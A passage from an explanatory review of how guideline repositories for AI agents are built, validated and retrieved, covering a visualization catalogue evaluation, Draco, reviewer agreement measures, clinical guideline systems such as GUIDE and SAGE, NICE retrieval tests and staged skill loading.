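The entries call for some caution because the model probably filled some sections from its general knowledge. The 781 guidelines have 7,810 embeddings, ten each, so every guideline must have text in all eight sections. Few research papers give the exceptions, drawbacks, common mistakes and remedies for each of their findings, and a compilation of experiments that ranks charts by accuracy and speed is even less likely to. The model's additions may well be right, but they appear under the same reference as the material from the source. It would help to instruct the model to leave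 a section empty when the source doesn't cover it.

### Testing the catalogue on generated charts

To test whether the catalogue improves charts, the team ran a paired evaluation with 35 requests from VisEval, a benchmark of requests for charts based on database tables. They chose requests whose data would support several reasonable designs. Each request came in two versions, one that named a chart type ("show the number of films for each type in a pie chart") and one that left the choice open. Three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) answered every version in three charting libraries, with and without guidelines, for a total of 35 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,260 attempts.

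In the runs with guidelines, a program used the labels to narrow down the catalogue, and GPT-5.3 Codex then chose suitable entries based on their titles, descriptions and contexts. The model drawing the chart received the advice from those entries. This used about 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per request, because the team wanted to avoid missing relevant guidelines and did not try to limit token use. With or without guidelines, the model could revise its chart up to three times after an automatic review.

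VisJudge-7B, a model trained to rate charts, scored each result three times on six measures, and the team averaged the scores. Of the 1,260 attempts, 1,244 produced a usable chart, which left 613 complete pairs.

| Outcome | Result with guidelines |
|---|---|
| Average score | +0.125 (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.155) |
| Higher score | 434 pairs (70.8%) |
| Equal score | 57 pairs (9.3%) |
| Lower score | 122 pairs (19.9%) |
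| Average score when the request named a chart type | +0.132 |
| Average score when it left the type open | +0.118 |

The charts improved most in design style (+0.441) and in how well they conveyed an insight (+0.352). Readability rose by 0.096, and fidelity to the data fell by 0.066. Since the six changes average 0.125, the changes in the other two measures, composition and color harmony, must add up to about -0.07. The guidelines therefore made charts more stylish and better at conveying insights but not more accurate, which would be disappointing for a scientific report.

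Guidelines also made the choice of chart more consistent. When a request didn't specify a chart type, the models chose an average of 0.343 fewer different types for it with guidelines, but the confidence interval runs from 0.010 to 0.676, so the true reduction could be negligible.

The models still interpreted the same guidance differently. In one case, two models received a guideline recommending a single highlight and note to bring out the chart's message, but the request did not say what the message was. One model highlighted the highest of a set of minimum values and the other highlighted the lowest. The charting library also affected the results. An accessibility guideline recommends marking categories with something besides color. One model did this easily in Plotly with patterned fills, but produced a much weaker chart in Altair, which has no equally direct way to draw such fills.

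The scores come from a model that the team trusts only for comparisons, because it did not exactly reproduce the published scale when they checked it. More fundamentally, the control condition had no added text, so passages from the same papers and blog posts might have worked equally well. Because a model wrote the entries, the gain is also not evidence that expert review helps.

### Passages, constraints and symptoms

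Guidelines can also be written in several other forms, which differ in what they can express and who can keep them up to date.

| Form | What it can express | Who can maintain it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain passages | Anything in the source, with conditions and advice often far apart | Anyone who can replace a document |
| Draco's constraints | Exact conditions on a chart's structure, and weighted preferences | People who can write and debug logic programs |
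| Entries in *little m* | Routes from a symptom to possible methods, with the information needed to choose | Engineers who know the process |
| Catalogue entries | Advice with reasons, conditions, exceptions and costs | Experts who can edit a structured text file |

Plain passages take the least work to prepare because nobody has to rewrite them. But a single research paper can use up thousands of tokens, and a search may return a paragraph of advice without the qualification that appears three pages later.

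Draco is at the other extreme. It is a system that holds visualization rules as logical constraints, which a program called a solver checks against a formal description of a chart. One rule forbids logarithmic scales on bars and areas. In simplified form,

violation if mark ∈ {bar, area} and scale = logarithmic.

The solver applies this rule the same way every time, as MYCIN's engine did. Draco can also express preferences. *Data Augmentation for Visualization Design Knowledge Bases* (Kim and Heer, 2025) describes how such systems weigh trade-offs using a number for each design feature, which they can learn from pairs of charts in which one is better than the other. Prose has no equivalent of these weights, so an agent that reads "usually prefer bars" cannot tell how much legibility to give up for them.

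Draco cannot easily express the kind of reasoning that the 18 experts described. The catalogue's team illustrates this with a bar chart of the water needed to produce different foods, which a designer wants to adapt for a grocery flyer. Draco flagged no problems with the chart. An agent using the catalogue suggested grouping the foods by category, because sorting the bars from highest to lowest put beef far from the proteins a shopper might buy instead. This is a single example chosen by the team, but it is hard to see how a rule about marks and scales could have produced the suggestion.

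A maintainer could give Draco's constraints to a language model, but the models in one study did not detect violations reliably. Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?*, tested two small models on 2,000 charts, giving them the same rules once as logical code and once in plain language. Plain language raised the F1 score for detecting violations from 0.058 to 0.145 for Gemma 3 4B, and from 0.073 to 0.082 for Llama 3.2 3B. All four scores are very poor, so the models' limited ability mattered much more than the wording. A larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 0.99 on the rule about logarithmic scales with the plain-language version, but only 0.04 on a rule about overlapping points.

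A companion study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), paraphrased 57 of Draco's 206 constraints and tested more models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at detecting violations in the text of the generated charts, with an F1 of 0.678. It was much better at repairing faulty charts, with a success rate of 94.3%. Draco's solver supplied the answer key in both studies, so the scores measure agreement with the solver, which is perfect by definition. Still, when a rule can be stated exactly and checked by a solver, there is little reason to have a model judge it. A repository can hold constraints for a chart's structure and prose for its audience and purpose.

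The industrial agent *little m* organizes its knowledge around problems. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *little m*, built it to draft mathematical models for controlling industrial processes, and gave it 55 entries that each start from something an engineer might observe. One concerns an evaporator, which concentrates a liquid by boiling off water. The symptom is that the concentration of the product varies after the incoming liquid changes, and operators who receive their measurements late keep adjusting the steam and overshoot. The entry then gives:

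- the objective, to keep the concentration stable within the limits of the steam system and without wasting energy;
- candidate methods, each with a condition, such as correcting for changes in the incoming liquid in advance if the plant measures them reliably;
- the information needed, including flow rates, measurement delays and operating limits;
- mathematical patterns that the model can reuse, such as balances of material and energy;
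- a boundary, which tells the agent to leave missing limits and timings unresolved and not to guess them.

Finding entries by symptom suits a user who knows what is going wrong but not which method to look for. Many faults can produce the same symptom, so Ye and colleagues use the symptom to find an entry, not to confirm the cause. They store each entry's sources and maintenance history separately from the text the agent searches, so that the entry can stand alone and a person can still audit it.

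The entries made a small difference in a test on 50 textbook problems. Removing them lowered the score for matching the constraints in the reference solutions from 0.418 to 0.381, for choosing the right variables from 0.733 to 0.720, and for the objective from 0.518 to 0.510. This test, too, compared the entries only with no added text, so it does not show that starting from symptoms works better than another arrangement. Ye and colleagues also note that every new field would need its own expert curation. A readable format makes that work easier, but the expert still has to know which conditions justify each method.

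### How binding is a guideline?

None of the catalogue's eight sections records how strictly an agent should follow the advice. The word "guideline" doesn't make this clear either, because readers understand it differently. In *Guidelines Are Not Rules*, Chinni, Rahman and colleagues (2026) first asked 13 participants in a seminar on visualization guidelines to rate 13 terms from loose to strict and from specific to broad. Participants most often placed "guideline" in the middle of both scales, but their ratings covered the whole range. They agreed much more about "standard", which they saw as strict and fairly specific.

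A wider survey of visualization researchers had similar results. Thirty people judged which of 17 terms were most alike, and the terms differed mainly in strictness. Another 42 rated the terms on four scales, and "guideline" again fell near the middle of each. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and all were from one field, so clinicians or building inspectors might agree more closely.

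Chinni and colleagues searched 3,877 IEEE VIS conference papers published from 1990 to 2024 and found 118 that used "guideline" for advice arising from their own work. The word covered measures for judging a technique, tentative advice from an experiment, and lessons from building a system. Neither a reader nor a model that extracts guidelines from such papers can infer from the word how strong the authors meant the advice to be.

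An agent that treats every entry as a strict rule will refuse to draw a rainbow-colored map that a designer has good reason to want. If it treats every entry as a suggestion, it may decide that counting cells is acceptable this once. The catalogue's format would allow a label such as "strength:required", and a maintainer can turn the strictest guidelines into decision trees or executable rules, which leave the agent less room for interpretation. Someone who knows the field has to assign that strength. Otherwise, two reviewers could approve the same entry while one thinks it is a requirement and the other thinks it is a tip.

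## How practitioners validate the entries

Reviewers may check different things before approving an entry. One may compare it with the cited paper, while another may judge whether it is good advice without reading the paper. Entries approved either way would carry the label "expert-validated", so users need to know which check the reviewer made.

### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | How to check it |
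|---|---|
| The entry matches its source | Compare each statement and condition with the cited passage |
| The advice is sound | Examine the evidence, including studies that point the other way |
| Practitioners agree with it | Have several of them rate it independently |
| It helps an agent | Run the agent on the same tasks with and without it |

An entry can pass one of these checks and fail another. A rule to enter n = 300 for three mice would match the practice in many published papers and still be wrong. The advice to synchronize branches before a large refactoring may be sound, but the catalogue entry's claim that it leads to 41% fewer merge conflicts does not match the merge study.

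Experts can agree on bad advice. Lazic and colleagues found pseudoreplication in nearly half of the animal studies they sampled, so a panel of those studies' authors might well approve a rule that allows it. Experts can also disagree about sound advice because they have different readers in mind. *Structured Visualization Design Knowledge for Grounding Generative Reasoning and Situated Feedback* (Gyarmati, Moritz and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 visualization experts, who often differed in this way.

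*SkillCT* (2026), a benchmark of skill quality, points out that an agent may succeed with a skill whose instructions are incomplete. For example, an entry whose mouse rule omits the condition about shared cages would pass every test in which each mouse received its own dose.

Few developers state which of the four claims they have checked, though Kassis and colleagues describe their checks as "authoring and maintenance, not domain validation".

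### Reading every entry or a sample

In a full review, practitioners read every entry alongside its source. Usually two of them work independently and a third settles their disagreements. If each reading takes ten minutes, two reviewers need about 667 hours in total for 2,000 entries.

A sample audit is much cheaper, but it only estimates how many entries are bad. Suppose a share p of the entries is bad. The chance that n randomly chosen entries are all good is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

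(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If reviewers find no errors in 200 entries, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% by the rule of three, or 30 bad entries in a repository of 2,000. Lowering that limit to two bad entries would take 3,000 clean checks by the same rule, which is more than the repository contains, so a team that needs that much certainty has to review every entry.

The formula also holds only if reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 200), or about 1.9% (38 entries). The formula also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a misleading heading. A sensible compromise is to read all the high-risk entries and sample the rest.

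### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa compares how often two reviewers agree with their expected agreement, which is how often they would agree by chance given how often each one approves entries. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two reviewers check 100 entries and each approves 90. Both approve 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84%. By chance, they would both approve 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11, which means the reviewers hardly agree about which entries are bad.

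When reviewers give scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In one common form,

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + remaining variance).

An ICC near 1 means the scores vary mainly because the items differ, while one near 0 means they vary mainly because the raters differ or for no clear reason. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when raters agree less than expected by chance.

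### Appraising how a guideline was made

AGREE II is a questionnaire for judging how a clinical guideline was developed. It has 23 items, each scored from 1 to 7, in six domains. These cover the guideline's aims, who took part in writing it, the rigor of its development, how clearly it presents its advice, how much it helps readers apply that advice, and whether its authors were free of outside interests. The scores in each domain are added up across appraisers and rescaled to a percentage. A team building a repository could use AGREE II to exclude guidelines with no systematic search or no funding statement. But the scores apply to a whole guideline, so they can't separate its good recommendations from its bad ones.

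*Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* (2026) applied AGREE II to 227 rehabilitation guidelines in English and Chinese. Only 32 (14%) met the team's standard for high quality, which was at least 60% in every domain except applicability. Of those 32, 30 had gone through external review. AGREE II awards points for external review, so part of the association between external review and high quality is built into the scoring.

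The four experts who scored the guidelines had low agreement at first, with intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) from −0.09 to 0.66 across the domains. A consensus meeting raised these to between 0.43 and 0.81. The team then wrote a workbook that grouped the seven points of the scale into three performance levels and gave examples for each item. In the next round, the ICCs were 0.84 to 0.93. The experts had already scored and discussed the guidelines by then, so the workbook may not explain all of the improvement. Agreement stayed about as high in later rounds, after the team had updated its search.

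The team next gave the workbook to two AI agents, which retrieved passages from it while appraising 221 of the guidelines:

| Appraiser | ICC with experts, AGREE II alone | ICC with experts, workbook added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent using DeepSeek-R1 | 0.613 | 0.709 |
| Agent using o1-mini | 0.629 | 0.687 |

The two human experts in this comparison had an ICC of 0.752 with each other. All these figures come from a modified ICC that rescales the scores and penalizes disagreements differently in each domain, so they aren't directly comparable with ICCs from other studies.

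The workbook is in effect a small guideline repository, and it brought both agents into closer agreement with the experts. The team acknowledges that this reflects greater consistency within a shared framework. If the experts were wrong about what counts as a rigorous search, the agents would learn the same mistake from the workbook and the ICC would still rise. The agents also sometimes cited the wrong section of a guideline or read too much into ambiguous text. However, on six guidelines about knee ligament surgery, the DeepSeek-R1 agent took 5.4 minutes per guideline, while two human experts averaged 11.2.

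### Asking a panel in Delphi rounds

In a Delphi process, practitioners rate draft statements in rounds. Each panelist rates privately, then sees the spread of the others' ratings before rating again. Private ratings make it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The statements can come from existing documents, much as a repository's entries do. In the case study *A demonstration of using formal consensus methods within guideline development*, committee members anonymously rated 28 statements, drafted from published guidelines, on topics such as vitamins, minerals and fluid volume.

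High AGREE scores do not guarantee that such a panel will approve a guideline. In 2004, for the study *Rigorous Development does not Ensure that Guidelines are Acceptable to a Panel*, Nuckols, Lim and colleagues assembled 11 clinicians, including surgeons, chiropractors, a physical therapist and occupational medicine specialists. All of them reported favorable attitudes toward guidelines. The panel rated five guidelines for treating back, shoulder and wrist disorders on 16 topics, such as when surgery is appropriate for carpal tunnel syndrome.

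The clinicians first rated each topic alone on a scale from 1 to 9, then met for a day to discuss their disagreements and rate again. A guideline counted as valid on a topic if the median rating was 7 or higher and the panel was not split. The panel was split if at least four panelists rated it 1 to 3 and at least four rated it 7 to 9. Nuckols and colleagues did not force a consensus, so they marked a topic as uncertain when the panel was split.

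All five guidelines had scored between 0.81 and 0.88 out of 1 for rigor of development on the original version of AGREE, but the panel judged them valid on only 6% to 50% of the topics each covered. The panel rated most of the other topics uncertain rather than invalid. The panelists relied on their own knowledge and did not review the literature afresh, so in some cases the guideline may have been right and the panel wrong.

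The panel rated at most 80 combinations of topic and guideline in its one-day meeting. At that pace, 2,000 entries would take 11 specialists 25 days of meetings, plus the time to rate entries individually beforehand. Delphi rounds are probably practical only for entries that are risky or contested.

### How much experts add in GUIDE

Two newer systems try to save experts' time by showing them only the difficult cases. The first, GUIDE (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026), drafts and updates clinical guidelines. Experts first check the clinical question. Two agents, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on DeepSeek-R1, then separately search for studies, select them, extract their data and grade the evidence. When the agents disagree, a reviewing agent calls in an expert. A simulated panel of agents, in roles such as health economist and patient representative, then drafts a recommendation for the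 experts to decide on.

Lin and colleagues tested GUIDE on 12 questions from eye-care guidelines by NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. They then repeated the analysis with a fully automated version:

| Measure, judged against NICE | GUIDE | Automated version |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's studies that it selected (recall) | 88.85% | 79.80% |
| Selected studies that NICE had included (precision) | 84.60% | 66.09% |
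| Data extracted correctly | 98.02% | 85.30% |
| Matching judgements on risk of bias | 82.80% | 69.54% |
| Exactly consistent recommendations | 83.33% (10 of 12) | 50.00% (6 of 12) |

These differences don't measure the experts' contribution, because the automated version also lacked the reviewing agent, the assistant that carried out experts' instructions, and the second model. It used only one GPT-4.1 agent at each step. Romanov and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among different models can improve accuracy without any expert. A fairer test would keep both models and replace the expert with a third model that settles their disagreements.

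The result for recommendations is even less informative about experts. The experts took no part in this test's final deliberation, because they might have remembered NICE's answers. Each step also started from NICE's materials, so the experts' corrections at earlier steps could not have improved the final recommendations. The fall from ten to six may be due to replacing the simulated panel with one agent, or to chance. Even if all four changes went in the same direction, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

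Other results are better evidence that experts help. The two models disagreed about 22 studies at the last stage of selection, and the experts' decisions matched NICE's on 21 of them. The experts also noticed when a study left out information. The automated version often treated the word "sealed" in a trial report as enough to show that the researchers had properly concealed which treatment came next, but the experts saw that the details needed to support this were missing.

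However, experts can't correct errors that GUIDE never shows them. All the data errors in GUIDE's main test were missing numbers, and none triggered an alert because the reviewing agent looked only for mismatches. On 20 questions from other medical specialties, 18.87% of the data was missing.

Lin and colleagues also tried GUIDE on a current question, whether to offer cataract patients lenses that work for both distance and near vision. Two specialists using GUIDE finished in 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of their own work, while a separate committee took 23 days without it. Both groups changed NICE's 2017 advice from "do not offer" to "consider". Fifteen other cataract specialists then rated the three versions without knowing who had produced each. Ten of the 15 agreed with GUIDE's version, 11 with the committee's and two with the original. This is encouraging, but 15 raters are too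 few to show that the two new versions are equally good.

### Errors that SAGE approves automatically

The second system, SAGE, works on companies' instructions for people who label data. Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how it splits each document into separate rules and checks that every rule has the required fields. A language model then scores the rule from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness, fit with its audience, category and severity. The lowest of the five scores decides what happens next:

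- if it is 4 or 5, SAGE approves the rule automatically;
- if it is 2 or 3, a human reviews the rule;
- if it is 1, SAGE rejects the rule.

Using the lowest score prevents an incomplete rule from passing just because it is very clear. SAGE also sends reviewers every rule that it inferred rather than found in the document, and rules that seem to contradict others.

SAGE extracted 3,896 rules from 115 documents and removed 117 duplicates. It approved 2,698 of the remaining rules automatically, sent 1,081 to reviewers and rejected none. Managers estimated that they needed two to three days to process a document by hand, compared with 20 to 100 minutes with SAGE, including human review.

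A wrong rule can still score well. For example, "Set n to the total number of cells measured" is wrong, but it is clear, suits its audience and belongs in an obvious category. The five criteria do not include whether a rule matches its source. SAGE does measure each rule's similarity to the source text, and by that measure 3.2% of the rules had no support. But Sedigin and colleagues do not list low similarity among the triggers for human review, and a rule that has lost the word "not" would probably still look similar to its source.

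Sedigin and colleagues compared the model's decisions with those of experts who labelled 300 rules without seeing its scores. The model and the experts agreed on 93.33% of the rules, with a kappa of 0.813. The model's precision was 0.941 and its recall 0.974. If precision here means the share of approved rules that experts also accepted, these figures imply roughly the following counts:

| | Experts accepted | Experts rejected |
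|---|---|---|
| Model approved | 223 | 14 |
| Model did not approve | 6 | 57 |

So the model approved about one in five of the rules that experts rejected, despite the high overall agreement. If the same precision holds for the 2,698 automatic approvals, about 160 of them are rules that an expert would have rejected. The rate could change with a different scoring model. *SkillEval* (2026) cites research in which language models' verdicts changed with the order of the candidates, or after code edits that didn't affect the code's behavior.

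SAGE's method of improving itself doesn't address this problem. When reviewers approve a rule without editing it, SAGE uses their decision to calibrate the scoring model. But reviewers see only the rules in the queue, so the model gets no feedback on errors it approved with high confidence. A hurried reviewer who approves a bad rule unchanged would make the calibration worse.

A random audit of the automatic approvals would help catch errors. If 5.9% of the approvals are bad, a sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. Checking 50 rules would add little work to the 1,081 already waiting for review, and any errors found could be used to recalibrate the model.

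### Testing approved entries on an agent

A reviewer may not be able to tell from an entry's text whether it will help an agent. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much model-written skills improved agents' performance, then showed GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for a human reviewer, 151 pairs of these skills and asked which in each pair was better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two skills' effects differed by at least five percentage points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it usually preferred the worse skill. Practitioners might do better, but the study did not test any.

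One pair of skills for spreadsheet work suggests why the model chose badly. The less useful skill gave general advice, such as "resolve the contract before coding". The more useful one described a specific failure, that some programs don't calculate formulas, and told the agent to compute the values in advance.

Huang and colleagues derived three criteria from comparisons like this: whether a skill explains how failures happen, gives specific actions, and lists dangerous actions to avoid. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 73.8% of the time using these criteria. That figure may be too high, because the criteria came from the same collection of skills. But adding them to the instructions for writing new skills improved agents' results in all nine combinations the team tested, by an average of 1.55 percentage points. A practitioner reviewing a repository could look for the same three things.

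A test result from one agent may not hold for another. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared results on 87 tasks with and without the same skills, using nine combinations of model and harness. On 32 of the tasks (36.78%), the skills helped some combinations and hurt others, partly because some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedures. A record that an entry helps agents should therefore name the model and harness tested, and maintainers need to repeat the test when they change either.

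## Finding the right guideline and putting it in front of the model

An approved guideline has no effect unless it is in the model's context window when the agent needs it. Developers mostly use one of two methods. A search program can pick out relevant passages before the model starts its answer, or the model can select and open relevant items from a short list of everything available.

### Cutting guidelines into passages

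In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) applied the search method to the guidelines of NICE, the English body whose eye-care advice served as the answer key for GUIDE. They downloaded 2,164 NICE documents and kept the 300 that give general clinical, public health or social care advice. These average 9,611 words.

A whole guideline is too large a unit for search, because a doctor's question usually concerns a page or less. Lewis and colleagues therefore cut each guideline at its main and secondary headings and then adjusted the pieces:

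- They split any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, and repeated 50 tokens on both sides of the cut.
- They merged any piece shorter than 200 tokens with a neighbour.

This left 10,195 passages, known as chunks. The limits are a compromise, because a long passage covers several topics and so matches a question about any one of them less well, while a short passage is more likely to lose its conditions. The 50 repeated tokens are only about two sentences, so they can't include a condition from further away.

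A guideline's layout can also indicate which patients an instruction applies to. NICE's thyroid guideline lists two groups who may need a pair of blood tests: adults with a suspected pituitary problem, and children and young people. A sentence below the list adds a third test if the first result is low. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly applied that sentence to the adults, but the language model that graded the answer applied it only to the children and young people, because of the indentation, and marked the answer down.

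### Ranking passages by words and by meaning

The older way to rank passages is to look for the words of the question. Lewis and colleagues used a standard formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each word q in the question:

score = Σ IDF(q) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL)).

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k₁ and b, which the team tuned to 1.7 and 0.83, control how much repetition and length matter. IDF gives rare words more weight:

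IDF(q) = log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) + 1),

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. With 10,195 passages, a word that appears in ten of them has almost ten times the weight of one that appears in 5,000. Repetition counts for less and less. In a passage of average length, a second mention raises a word's contribution by 46%, and no number of mentions can raise it above 2.7 times that of a single one.

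BM25 is good at finding an unusual drug name, but it can't match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". Embeddings can, because they compare texts by meaning. Lewis and colleagues embedded every passage in advance. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and ranks the passages by their similarity to the question.

Even a passage very similar to the question may not apply. In an illustration by Lewis and colleagues, the question is whether to consider a clot-dissolving treatment for a patient who has had symptoms for a month. The relevant passage has a similarity of 0.95, but it recommends the treatment only for symptoms that have lasted less than 14 days. The search has found the right passage, but the model still has to apply the 14-day limit and answer no.

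To combine the two rankings, the team gave each passage a score based on its position in both:

combined score = 5 / (40 + rank by embeddings) + 1 / (40 + rank by BM25).

Suppose passage A ranks first by embeddings and 20th by BM25, while passage B ranks second by embeddings and first by BM25. A scores 5/41 + 1/60 = 0.139 and B scores 5/42 + 1/41 = 0.143, so B ranks above A. Finally, a reranker model processes the question together with each of the top 15 passages and sorts them again. This is more accurate than comparing separate embeddings of the question and the passage, but it would take too much computation to run on all 10,195 passages.

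### Measuring the search

Two measures describe how well such a search works when each question has one correct passage. Recall at k is the share of questions whose correct passage is among the first k results. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct passage.

If the correct passages for three questions rank first, second and tenth, recall at 1 is 1/3, recall at 5 is 2/3, and recall at 10 is 1. The MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3 = 0.53. MRR is higher when the search ranks the right passage closer to the top, but recall at 10 is more relevant if the model will read all ten passages.

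Lewis and colleagues tested their system on 7,901 questions:

| Search method | MRR | Recall at 1 | Recall at 10 | Worst rank of a correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.625 | 48.2% | 88.7% | 9,908 |
| Best embeddings | 0.826 | 71.8% | 98.5% | 251 |
| Both combined | 0.814 | 69.9% | 98.9% | 185 |
| Both, with reranker | not reported | 81.0% | 99.1% | not reported |

The paper's abstract gives an MRR of 0.814, measured before reranking, alongside recall of 81% and 99.1%, measured on the full system. The recall figures imply that the full system's MRR is at least 0.84. Adding BM25 slightly lowered MRR and recall at 1, and the reranker then raised recall at 1 substantially. The team did not try the reranker with embeddings alone, so BM25 may add almost nothing.

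The team's questions probably favour the system. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, received each passage and wrote a question that a clinician or patient might ask to find it. The questions are therefore likely to share vocabulary with the passages, and every one of them has an answer in the collection. A request that shares no words with the relevant entry is much harder to match. Lewis and colleagues found that most of the poor results came from overly vague questions, which real users often ask.

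The test is too strict in one respect, because it counts a miss when the search ranks a different but equally useful passage first. It is more reliable for comparing methods than for predicting performance in a clinic. Shared vocabulary should help BM25 most, so embeddings' large lead over BM25 is probably real.

### What the answer tests compared

The team then compiled 70 questions with reference answers from the guidelines. They gave five models the ten best passages for each question and told them to use nothing else, and GPT-4.1-Mini graded the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on faithfulness with the passages and 34.8% without them. This gain of 64.7 percentage points is the paper's most prominent result, but the other four models gained only 40 to 43 points.

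Faithfulness is a poor way to compare models given the guideline text with models answering without it. It measures the share of claims that the text supports, so a model answering from memory gets no credit for a correct statement that the text doesn't contain. Without passages, o4-mini scored well below the much smaller GPT-4.1-Nano, which had 55.0%, and that would be strange if faithfulness reflected medical knowledge. The low scores without passages mainly show that the models weren't quoting NICE.

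A more useful comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4 when it could search NICE's own website. Its faithfulness was 58.9% from memory, 88.3% with web search and 99.1% when given the ten passages. Ordinary search of NICE's text therefore accounted for almost three quarters of the gain.

Seven clinicians from the National Health Service also judged answers to the 70 questions, but only from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both of which had the passages. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's answers as unsafe and three of o4-mini's. The clinicians saw no answers written without the passages, so these results don't show whether grounding makes answers safer.

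Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) have already quoted the figure out of context. Their paper, *MDIA*, describes their medical agent and argues for adding guideline retrieval to it. As evidence that retrieval helps, they write that the NICE system "reduced unsafe responses by 67%". The abstract by Lewis and colleagues has nearly the same words followed by "compared to O4-Mini". Without that phrase, a comparison of two grounded models reads as an effect of grounding. Extractors make the same kind of error when they drop a guideline's conditions.

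The difference between the two models is also less certain than it looks. All seven clinicians judged the same 70 answers from each model, so their ratings are not independent. If they mostly objected to the same answers, the difference is about two questions.

The clinicians' ratings show that the automatic faithfulness measure can miss unsafe answers. Of the five grounded models, o4-mini had the highest faithfulness but gave three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1. Most of the unsafe answers left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. An answer can omit a vital criterion and still be fully faithful, because faithfulness only requires support for the claims it makes. The grading model rated the ten passages as containing all the information needed, so the omissions probably arose when the models wrote their answers.

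Small changes in wording matter too. In one answer, o4-mini wrote that clinicians should "offer" mirror therapy after a stroke, where the guideline says "consider". NICE uses "offer" for stronger recommendations, so the model overstated the recommendation. The automatic grader did catch this error.

Each of the 70 questions drew on a single guideline, but a patient with several conditions may need advice from three or four. The team also did not test whether the system declines questions that NICE has never addressed. The search always returns the ten nearest passages, even when they are all irrelevant, so declining depends on the model detecting that none of them answers the question.

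### Loading skills in stages

Skills reach the model differently. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires each skill's folder to contain a file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by the instructions. According to Anthropic, an agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup and opens the rest of a skill only if a task seems to call for it. This design is known as progressive disclosure.

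The open library by Kassis and colleagues, which contains the mouse rule, has 163 skills for scientific work. Its text is divided very unevenly among the three stages:

| Text | When the agent reads it | Tokens in the library | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and descriptions | Always | 14,246 | 67 per skill |
| Instructions | When it judges a skill relevant | 482,506 | 2,857 per skill |
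| Reference documents | When the instructions point to them | 2,480,674 | 2,000 per document |

The descriptions take up 7.1% of a 200,000-token context window, and opening one typical skill brings the total to 8.6%. Kassis and colleagues give 46 example research projects, which typically use ten skills each. The descriptions and the instructions for a typical project's skills fill 23.9% of the window. If the agent also opened every reference document for those skills, 29 of the 46 projects would overflow the window.

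A qualification stated at one stage may not reach the next. The library's front page describes the imaging and pathology skills as suitable only for research, but the agent reads the instruction files, not the front page. Kassis and colleagues searched the instruction files for explicit limits on scope and confirmed them in only 10 of the 163, including two of the six skills for imaging, neuroscience and pathology. Their search may have missed some wordings. Any condition that an agent must respect should be in the files it reads.

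### Choosing between similar descriptions

With staged loading, the agent has to choose a skill based on about 67 tokens of description, which is hard when several skills cover related work. The mouse rule, for example, is in a skill called "experimental-design". An agent analysing existing data may load only a skill for single-cell analysis and never read the rule.

Kassis and colleagues compared the words in all 13,203 pairs of skill descriptions. Most pairs had little in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical skill scored 0.15 for similarity to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair, two toolkits for working with chemical structures, scored 0.40. Some descriptions name a neighbouring skill and explain when to use it instead, and 17 of the 20 closest pairs have such a pointer. But a skill for infographics and one for scientific diagrams scored 0.36 and had none.

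Word overlap alone can't establish whether an agent would confuse two skills. Kassis and colleagues did not measure how often an agent chooses the right skill from their library, or whether the library improves the agent's work. They recommend installing only the skills a project needs, but they have not tested whether that helps.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested the effect of look-alikes directly, using invented skills such as one that adds up numbers and a look-alike that averages them. With up to 20 distinct skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always chose correctly. Giving each skill one look-alike reduced accuracy by 7% to 30%, and giving it two reduced it by 17% to 63%. In a separate test that mixed related and unrelated skills, accuracy was above 90% with 20 skills and about 20% with 200. Both models are now old, and newer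 ones may well tell the skills apart more reliably. GPT-4o already did better than GPT-4o-mini when there were many look-alikes.

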